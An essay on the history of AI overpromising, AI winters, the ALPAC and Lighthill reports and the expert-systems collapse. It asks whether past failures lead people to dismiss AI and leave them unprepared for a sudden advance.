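# Loss of faith in AI progress and the risk of being unprepared for a sudden breakthrough

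## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. It dates from the mid-1950s, and for much of its history researchers, funders and journalists expected results sooner than they came. Some people who worry about the risks of AI draw a lesson from this record. On their account, the disappointments taught the public and many experts to ignore the subject, so a sudden advance would find society without plans. The blogger Scott Alexander has set out one version. In its general form the argument has four claims:

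1. People have repeatedly promised capable AI too soon.
2. The disappointments that followed led people to dismiss the subject.
3. A large advance in AI can come with little warning.
4. People who had dismissed AI would then be unprepared.

The argument is that disappointment causes disbelief, which in turn causes unpreparedness. All three could be real without being related. The argument holds only if all its claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together a probability of only about 41%. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, since a society can be unprepared for AI without ever having heard of the field's early promises.

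### Terms

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it in two main ways. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1990s, uses programs that reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols. Today's AI uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples using many simple connected units.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply after AI fails to meet expectations. AI researchers coined the phrase themselves. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of a commercial boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

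A stall is a claimed halt or marked slowdown in AI progress. The claim may be about one method, one measure (such as a test on which scores have stopped rising) or the whole field. Problems with a single method or test are weak evidence that the whole field has halted.

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. A failed promise differs slightly because it predicts an achievement and does not call for protective action. The argument depends on the assumption that repeated failed promises dull people's attention much as repeated false alarms might, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

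A sudden advance is an increase in AI capabilities that is large compared with the earlier trend, or that arrives faster than institutions can respond. Progress exactly on trend may still be sudden in the second sense if it is too fast for a legislature to respond. Preparedness means having plans, skills, rules and defences in place before an advance makes them necessary.

### What would confirm or refute each claim

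Claim 1 is the easiest to check because predictions have dates. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. A long run of such misses would confirm the claim. The claim would be weaker if the optimists were few or if later writers had exaggerated what they predicted, and both are true to some extent. Muehlhauser, who checked the original sources, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but thinks people commonly overstate how much hype some of the best-known predictions contained. In the earliest expert survey he knows of, from 1972, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

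Muehlhauser reads the AI boom of the early 1980s as mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using rules that programmers draw from interviews. Some of them worked, such as R1, which configured orders for new computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The later collapse of the expert systems market is weak evidence about whether human-level AI was near, because few people in the boom had promised it.

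Claim 2 is harder to test because it concerns people's reasons. It would gain support if people who had lived through a disappointment, or had just read about one, took AI less seriously than otherwise similar people. Some doubters do cite the old failures. When readers of the website MetaFilter discussed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one replied that AI "has been ten years away for much longer than I have been alive." Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. But this silence would support the claim only if experts were dismissing AI, and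 they may just have been cautious after a bad forecast.

The claim would fail if people ignored AI for other reasons, and at least two are possible. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources. He left afraid that "speculative concerns about a technology that didn't exist" were distracting them from the world's poorest people. That worry doesn't depend on remembering the 1970s. Yudkowsky's essay suggests embarrassment as another reason. It describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, whatever they believe about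 the fire.

The best support for claim 3 would be cases in which AI's abilities rose well above their earlier trend while informed people still thought such a rise was far off. The claim would be weaker if forecasters could have seen each advance coming from trends they already tracked. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he failed to foresee generative AI, the programs that produce text and images, a decade ahead. He had also said that for all he knew human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he had thought of this as radical uncertainty. One expert's surprise is modest evidence, since others may have seen more. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* notes that the chatbot ChatGPT appeared well before AI could transform the world, and that many experts then changed their minds. This gave some warning, so Yudkowsky's essay, which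 had argued that no clear signal would come, looks partly wrong.

Claim 4, that dismissal causes unpreparedness, can be tested by comparing governments, firms and schools that expected little from AI with similar ones that expected a lot. If the claim is right, those that expected little should have fewer plans and defences. If both groups are equally unprepared, something else is the cause, perhaps the cost of preparing for an event with no known date.

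### Three kinds of doubt

"Dismissing AI" can mean doubting that it will advance, that it is dangerous, or that it is worth the money. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

*Should we be afraid of AI?* expresses doubt about progress, calling true AI "utterly implausible". The Conversation's *We've been here before* is more cautious, and compares present confidence in chatbots with Frank Rosenblatt's hopes for the perceptron, his early neural network. People can doubt that AI is dangerous and still have complete faith in its progress. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good expected that a sufficiently good machine would design better ones, take over all the problems of science and technology, and free people from the need to work. Doubt about financial returns is a separate matter. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever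 Live Up to Its Hype?* cited an analyst's examination of 40 AI start-ups as a sign that investments were not paying off.

Doubt about AI progress can turn into doubt about AI's dangers. When MIT Technology Review asked an AI researcher whether it was odd to have to explain that AI was not about to take over the world, the researcher called this a new concern, because for so many years AI had been "a disappointment". That judgement about slow progress explains a lack of worry about danger, but we can't infer from it whether a human-level machine would be safe once somebody built it.

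The consequences for preparedness also differ. A government that expects no advance will make no plans for one. If it expects an advance but no harm, it may adopt AI eagerly without defences. An investor who thinks AI companies are overpriced may still be quite ready for what the technology does.

Doubt about AI progress can also mean either "not soon" or "never", and past failures support only "not soon". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) accepted that AI had proved harder than some pioneers thought, but denied that this showed it to be unfeasible. He blamed the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s on hardware, which he expected to stop being an obstacle as computers improved. Researchers' machines ran at about a million operations per second, and he estimated that the human brain ran at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>, at least a hundred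 million times faster. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that a supercomputer had passed his lower figure, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. This doesn't refute his narrower point, made in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, that any picture of 2050 that simply leaves out human-level AI "is making a big assumption".

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, drafted in 2006 and published in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008) is an influential account of the field's bad reputation. It argues that AI researchers felt able to make the same broken promises because people find it very easy to think they know far more about AI than they do. Yudkowsky writes that most observers conclude from the record that AI is hard. He agrees that it is, but does not think the difficulty explains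 the embarrassment, since building a star out of hydrogen is also hard and astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and then failing to do it.

He suggests that anthropomorphism may be part of the cause. We predict what other people will do by putting ourselves in their place, and we unknowingly do the same with anything we think of as intelligent. He cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil gave people stories about God. The subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once, but when they retold the stories, they described God as dealing with one event at a time. Subjects who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called "Uncomp" did the same, though to a lesser degree. A forecaster with no theory of how a program works can therefore still be confident about what it will do.

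The early history fits this diagnosis rather well. In a recollection that Muehlhauser includes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck say the first researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Another historian reports that most of them saw their ignorance of how humans think as a minor problem that they would overcome within years.

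One of Yudkowsky's examples now looks weaker. Some early researchers believed that a layered neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a method that adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky compared this belief to alchemy, but today's leading systems are layered neural networks trained by backpropagation. He objected that the researchers could not say why the method should work, though people who cannot explain a belief can still turn out to be right.

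He claims that false understanding produced the broken promises. His claim is about overconfidence among the people who build AI, whereas the four-claim argument is about disbelief among the people who watch. He fears that the same overconfidence will lead researchers who succeed in making an intelligent program to wrongly assume that it will be friendly. He also warns of unpreparedness, but he doesn't attribute it to disappointment. He thinks the word "intelligence" makes people picture Einstein beside other humans, when they should picture humans beside mice. They therefore underrate what a machine intelligence could do, pay too little attention to the risks, and lack the tools for making it safe when the time comes. If he is right, society could be just as unprepared even if AI researchers had only ever made modest, accurate forecasts.

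### The AI effect

Chess is also the standard example of another way progress can go unnoticed. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics replied that it had relied on brute-force calculation and understood nothing. This is an example of the AI effect, in which people stop thinking a problem takes intelligence once a machine solves it. A popular formulation, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

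*Toward Better AI Milestones* explains that people think of intelligence as mysterious, so when a program solves a problem by a method that isn't mysterious, they decide the problem never required intelligence. Then somebody proposes a harder test, and the cycle repeats.

AI's failures reinforce the disbelief in claim 2, while its successes contribute to the AI effect, and both make the field's record look worse than it is. People still count the failures against AI, but they come to see its successes, such as reading printed text or recognising speech, as ordinary software. During AI winters, some researchers added to this distortion by not calling their own work "artificial intelligence".

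It can be reasonable to revise a test of intelligence after a machine passes it. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, so people had good reason to think less of chess as a test after 1997. *Summits and Goalposts* makes a similar point about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. It argues that abilities that once seemed sufficient for "reasoning" or "creativity" may no longer seem so when a machine has them, and that the complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts is "too quick". But a revised test does not prove that AI has not progressed. A program can put people out of work or break into a computer network without meeting anyone's definition of intelligence.

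### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now work as agents that carry out long tasks for users, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. Whether these systems count as human-level AI depends on how strictly one reads "the full range of intellectual work". *Summits and Goalposts* says the best systems already meet some people's definitions of artificial general intelligence, which means much the same thing, but fall well short of others.

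## Overpromising and withdrawal in AI research, 1956 to the 1990s

AI took its name from a proposal to fund a summer workshop, which met at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within two years, two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had published deadlines for what computers would achieve. Simon forecast a computer chess champion in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, which had close ties to the military. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), he and Newell also said that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they were doing their duty as scientists and wanted intellectual leaders to concern themselves with developments "only a decade off".

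They therefore meant the promise partly as a warning, and some people started to prepare. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the effects of automation, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national committee on the subject. Garvey writes that fears of automation were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises. The four-claim argument predicts this sequence, though American unemployment also fell in those years, which would have calmed people anyway.

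### The forecasts and their corrections

These are the best known of the early forecasts that Muehlhauser examined:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | By 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | By 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines cause an explosive development in science | 1978 |
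| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 |
| 1970 | Minsky (disputed) | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |

Good was the most careful of the three. In 1959 he gave a range, 20 years multiplied or divided by one and a half, and made it conditional on anyone succeeding within a century. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, so he thought the machine was slightly further away than he had in 1959.

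Simon's "any work" forecast is probably the most quoted of these predictions. Muehlhauser thinks it is less clear than it looks, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so even if machines were better than people at every job, it would still make economic sense to use them where their lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. Simon seems to have had this in mind, since he introduced the forecast with "technologically" and the list of human jobs with "economically".

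Other remarks Simon made in 1960, which the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), also suggest that he meant something close to human-level AI. Simon thought it would take "much less than 25 years" before machines could replace "any and all human functions in organizations", and he expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He predicted that more people would then work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer as scientists and executives. Muehlhauser's correction is therefore too generous to him.

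Muehlhauser's doubts about the 1970 Minsky quotation are much better founded. The quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, recalled that the article described the robot hurrying from office to office, although his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could roam the moon for months. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "from four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this is from 1981, so what Minsky believed in 1970 is uncertain, though his 1967 forecast is in his own book.

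The 1972 survey is a better guide to what the wider field thought. In it, 27% of specialists expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, so nearly three in five expected it by 2022. The survey does not seem to have measured respondents' confidence, but the typical specialist's forecast was decades later than Simon's.

Some prominent people outside the field were not persuaded. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who admitted he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Three years later Pierce became chairman of the committee whose report led to the first large withdrawal of funding.

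### Why early successes misled people

A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people treat a simple program that works as proof that they are already on the way to a practical, intelligent machine. It said that people who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion.

Many early programs solved problems by searching. A program would list every action open to it, then every action that could follow each of those, and continue until it reached its goal. If there are *b* choices at each step and the solution takes *d* steps, it may have to examine *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences, which a machine checking a million a second can finish in a tenth of a second. A twenty-step problem has 10<sup>20</sup>, which would take the same machine about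 three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

Programmers could cut the search down with rules of thumb, but they had to find new rules for each kind of problem. Haigh describes how AI researchers then applied the new methods of complexity analysis and found that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or worse. No known method for solving an NP-complete problem stayed fast in every case as the problem grew. This finding ended hopes that one ingenious idea would solve everything, but useful programs were still possible because a method that fails on the hardest cases can work on many others.

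At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Minsky's students limited the combinatorial explosion by restricting their programs to small, simple worlds. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous result, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU. Winograd wrote it for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and carried out commands to move them with an imaginary robot arm. The table held so few kinds of object that Winograd could write a separate piece of code for each verb. SHRDLU could work out which object a pronoun referred to, point out ambiguities and answer questions about its own actions.

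Researchers hoped that the same techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general, but they didn't. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the impressive dialogue, and that the program never worked reliably even among its blocks. The method didn't extend further because a programmer can define "put" completely for a table of blocks, but that doesn't help define "promise" or "inherit". Danny Hillis first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined it a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

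### Dependence on a few sponsors

The way AI was funded made exaggeration worse. Haigh writes that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US military's research funder, is said to have outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined. MIT and Stanford received the largest share, without formally competing for it or committing to specific results. Researchers had few other sources of funding, since computers were expensive and AI had produced almost nothing that could be sold. Their laboratories depended on convincing a few officials that spectacular success was close.

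According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, researchers' first promises to ARPA had been much too optimistic, and their results fell well short. They felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, similarly recalled that when money was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

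Yudkowsky's explanation, that researchers overestimated how well they understood intelligence, fits the first round of promises, while Moravec's fits the later rounds, when people knew the work was hard and had a reason not to admit it. In that situation, learning from experience is not enough to stop overpromising. But the funding system cannot fully explain the failures. ARPA funded computer graphics and the forerunner of the internet in much the same way, and Haigh notes that graphics and several other areas of computing eventually surpassed the overoptimistic forecasts made for them.

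### The ALPAC report, 1966

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded about a decade of work on it, mainly to read Russian documents. In April 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, stresses that the committee chose to judge translation research on practical grounds alone. The research had to promise early savings, much better performance or an answer to an operational need.

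The committee therefore first asked whether the government was short of translators, and found it was not. ALPAC (1966) reported that one federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on all its translation. The committee was "puzzled" that agencies wanted to spend substantial sums on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. This objection would have been hard to answer even if machines had translated well.

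The machines translated poorly. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, mostly because of the correction and production work after the machine translation. Uncorrected output was cheaper to produce, but people took about twice as long to read it. Counting the readers' time as a cost, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

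The report also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. They read better than the output of systems from ten years later, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw, because the later systems had to handle unprepared text, whereas the 1954 program's builders had designed it for a small, restricted set of sentences. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but the program's restricted design also meant that the sponsors could have learned little from the demonstration.

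According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. Interest in it was "almost shameful" for years afterwards. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, thought the committee might leave the subject with "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

Hutchins adds that people can exaggerate the report's effect. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975. Hutchins (2014) also notes that the systems already in operation quickly gave many readers the information they needed, even though the quality was disappointing.

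The committee's position was milder than its reputation suggests. Pierce's covering statement urged the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, on a reasonably large scale. The committee had written that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, but many readers took this to mean that there was no prospect at all. Their misreading is some of the best evidence in the field's early history for the claim that disappointment causes people to dismiss a technology's prospects.

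### The Lighthill report, 1973

In Britain the doubts were about AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the AI group at Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to survey the field. Lighthill took two months. The council published his survey with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

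Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he identified mainly with building robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He argued that A and C had clear aims but little to do with each other, since A belonged with engineering and C with biology and psychology. In his view, AI was a single field only if someone could justify category B, and he found progress in that category the most disappointing.

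Lighthill's technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power" (quoted in Agar 2020, *What is science for?*). He praised SHRDLU highly but added that "one swallow does not make a summer". According to the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B.

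McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. McCarthy also said that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" if they took his three categories seriously. The categories had no obvious place for studying intelligence for its own sake, which many of these researchers thought they were doing.

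There is also some doubt about how independent the report was. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers, found that the research council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) likewise mentions a strong steer and the council's worries about cost. Haigh goes further and says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the council wanted to cut funding before the report gave reasons for doing so. Agar himself stresses Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that view might have disliked category B even if its robots had worked better.

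One history that Muehlhauser cites says that, as a result, the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities and academic confidence in the subject stayed low for almost a decade. Confidence later recovered. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, co-wrote a review in 1982 that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. A large national programme followed.

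American AI laboratories also lost funding in the early 1970s, and historians disagree about why. Moravec remembered that ARPA felt "duped" and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Garvey accepts this explanation. Haigh points instead to a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress passed the law because of Vietnam-era worries about the military's power over universities, and it would have hurt basic AI research even if researchers had kept every promise. Both causes probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

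### Growth in the 1970s

The usual history has two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 to 1993. Haigh argues that the first never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978, after the five years usually described as the darkest of the first winter. He also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977.

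Part of this growth must reflect the growth of computing in general, since American universities awarded about six times as many computer science degrees in 1980–81 as a decade earlier. But total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was attracting a rising share of ACM members.

Membership figures measure interest, but an AI winter also involves funding. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large ARPA contracts may have suffered, and suggests that their staff and graduates shaped the field's memory because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, remembered difficulties for basic research in the 1970s but thought the promise of applications had kept overall funding up. He called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

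Haigh's evidence is strong enough to reject a general collapse in the 1970s. The expectation of human-level AI within a couple of decades did collapse, along with the budgets of particular projects. This complicates claim 2, because thousands of people were joining the field in the same years that its leaders stopped talking about its original goal.

### Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

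The new recruits increasingly worked on expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had concluded that a program needed detailed knowledge of a subject more than powerful general reasoning. A "knowledge engineer" wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum said that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

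Digital's order-configuring program R1, also known as XCON, seemed to prove him right. According to Haigh, its first release had 480 rules, and almost every textbook account of expert systems explained how it had shortened deliveries by months. But the rules had to change whenever the products did, and by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the $40 million the company said it was saving, so Digital probably still came out ahead. Few other companies had a task that suited the method so well. These other companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, but found that they had to hire specialists who were also scarce to maintain it.

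In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments to warn of the danger it posed. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan could reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Garvey argues that AI researchers had by then lost the credibility to make promises, and that warning of a threat worked just as well. He also says the threat was empty, because the Japanese project was basic research with no plans for commercial products. The AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noted at the time that Japan's supposed ambitions were nearly the same as those Simon and Newell had said in 1958 were close to being achieved.

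The campaign succeeded in 1983, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme with a budget of about a billion dollars. Britain and the European Community started large programmes of their own. DARPA sold its programme to Congress with promises of military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan repeated the first-step fallacy on a much larger budget, assuming that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers became faster.

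Overselling alone does not explain why the market for expert systems collapsed. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came from university and industrial laboratories in the same period, started as bold and disputed ideas, and reached the market through start-ups. But database companies such as Oracle became some of the most successful businesses in the world. Ordinary companies could use a database without employing a team of specialists to rewrite it, which they mostly could not do with an expert system.

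### The winter foreseen in 1984

Some AI researchers saw the trouble coming. The panel that gave the AI winter its name met at the boom's main American conference, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Most of it can be compared with what Haigh and others report:

| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
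|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA dropped the vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its main effort to fast numerical computing, though its speech recognition work went well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan immediately leaves computing | The project was still running in 1989 |
| Every start-up fails and large companies lose interest | The expert-system market collapsed, and few companies kept up their investment |
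| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell sharply in the United States but rose steadily in South Korea |
| Researchers rename their projects | Work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" |

Haigh's claim that events followed the scenario "just as described" is somewhat too strong, as the Japanese and Korean cases show. AI was also becoming a standard part of computer science degrees at the time. The scenario was still a remarkably good forecast, although McDermott told the audience that he thought even a milder version unlikely.

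Roger Schank, also of Yale, did expect trouble. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them, so he expected the groups to produce less than the companies wanted. Company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and government funding would follow their opinion. He thought the press and the public hardly mattered. When he told people what he worked on, they would ask whether computers couldn't do that already, and he thought they would always believe that computers could. If he was right, an AI winter can happen when only the few people who control budgets lose faith.

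Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, said that the people in charge of the government's AI programmes were "pretty level-headed" and that funding was likely to continue. DARPA gave up on its vehicle three years later.

The mood lasted well into the 1990s. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls concern at the American AI association about an AI winter between 1993 and 1995. The journalist John Horgan writes in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* that when he went to interview Minsky for a 1993 profile, colleagues warned him not to ask too bluntly about AI's "falling fortunes".

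### Critics inside and outside the field

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field long before most of its sponsors lost patience. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, he argued that people often grasp what matters in a situation without working through explicit possibilities one by one, and that programs built to work through them would not get far beyond simple cases. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, because historians disagree about it and Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely replied to Dreyfus at the time, and often misrepresented him when they did.

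Dreyfus made this easier by writing carelessly. He often said that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages show that he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. The neural networks behind today's AI run on digital computers, so only the narrower claim has held up well.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This fairly describes a neural network, though in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from them for a decade or two. He also warned that predictions about technology tend to be too conservative, because people foresee faster trains but miss the aeroplane. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent more than 40 hours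 studying the field in the 1960s would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky. A well-informed person could therefore be sceptical at the time without concluding that AI would never work.

Minsky became a critic himself. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said in a speech at Boston University, according to a May 2003 Wired News story preserved in Spudboy100's mailing-list post *MINSKY Grumbles* (2003). He complained that each expert system had to start from nothing because none of them accumulated common sense. He knew of only one researcher, Douglas Lenat, who was seriously trying to supply it, by having people enter more than a million everyday facts and rules by hand. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, called the remarks "surprising and disappointing" and said the previous 15 years had been very exciting, with tremendous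 progress in learning, vision and robotics.

Russell judged progress by advances in particular abilities, whereas Minsky wanted a machine with the common sense of a small child and saw nobody getting closer to it. In a 2007 interview with Discover, Minsky denied that AI had gone bust in the 1980s and said that it had "run out of high-level thinkers". He said that none of the popular approaches, including neural networks, was making much progress because they were all fairly simple. He also blamed funders for wanting to know what researchers would do each month. Yet he thought that with five good programmers he could build his own design for a thinking machine in three to five years.

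Marvin Minsky was still complaining about stalled progress in AI in mid-2013, when the podcaster Nikola Danaylov interviewed him at a conference in Toronto. Danaylov's *Marvin Minsky on AI* (2013) lists why Minsky thought progress had stalled as one of the topics, and 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013) reports his explanation, a lack of jobs for bright young researchers. By then, the revival of neural networks that led to today's AI had already begun.

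## How far past failures should lower expectations

By the 2010s, anyone who doubted a new AI forecast could cite half a century of missed deadlines. Some doubters concluded that AI forecasters are unreliable, and others that human-level AI is a long way off. The second conclusion needs much more evidence. If a weather forecaster promises rain every day for a month and none falls, we have good reason to stop trusting the forecaster, but we still expect rain eventually.

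### The case for distrust

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been warning about AI hype since the collapse of expert systems. "With every bust there is a new boom," Brooks (1988) wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine. Start-ups were writing business plans around neural networks, which had already boomed once in the early 1960s. Researchers who remembered the first boom seemed less excited by the second, as if the first had "immunized" them. In a commentary he added in 2025, Brooks named generative AI and humanoid robots as the latest cases, and said that each wave's enthusiasts sincerely believe they have solved AI for good.

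Past failures are a good reason to lower expectations because researchers have been too confident about several different methods. If they had only been wrong about symbolic AI, a new method would be a reason to judge the field's prospects afresh. But if every new method produces the same confidence, that confidence is weak evidence that the newest one will work.

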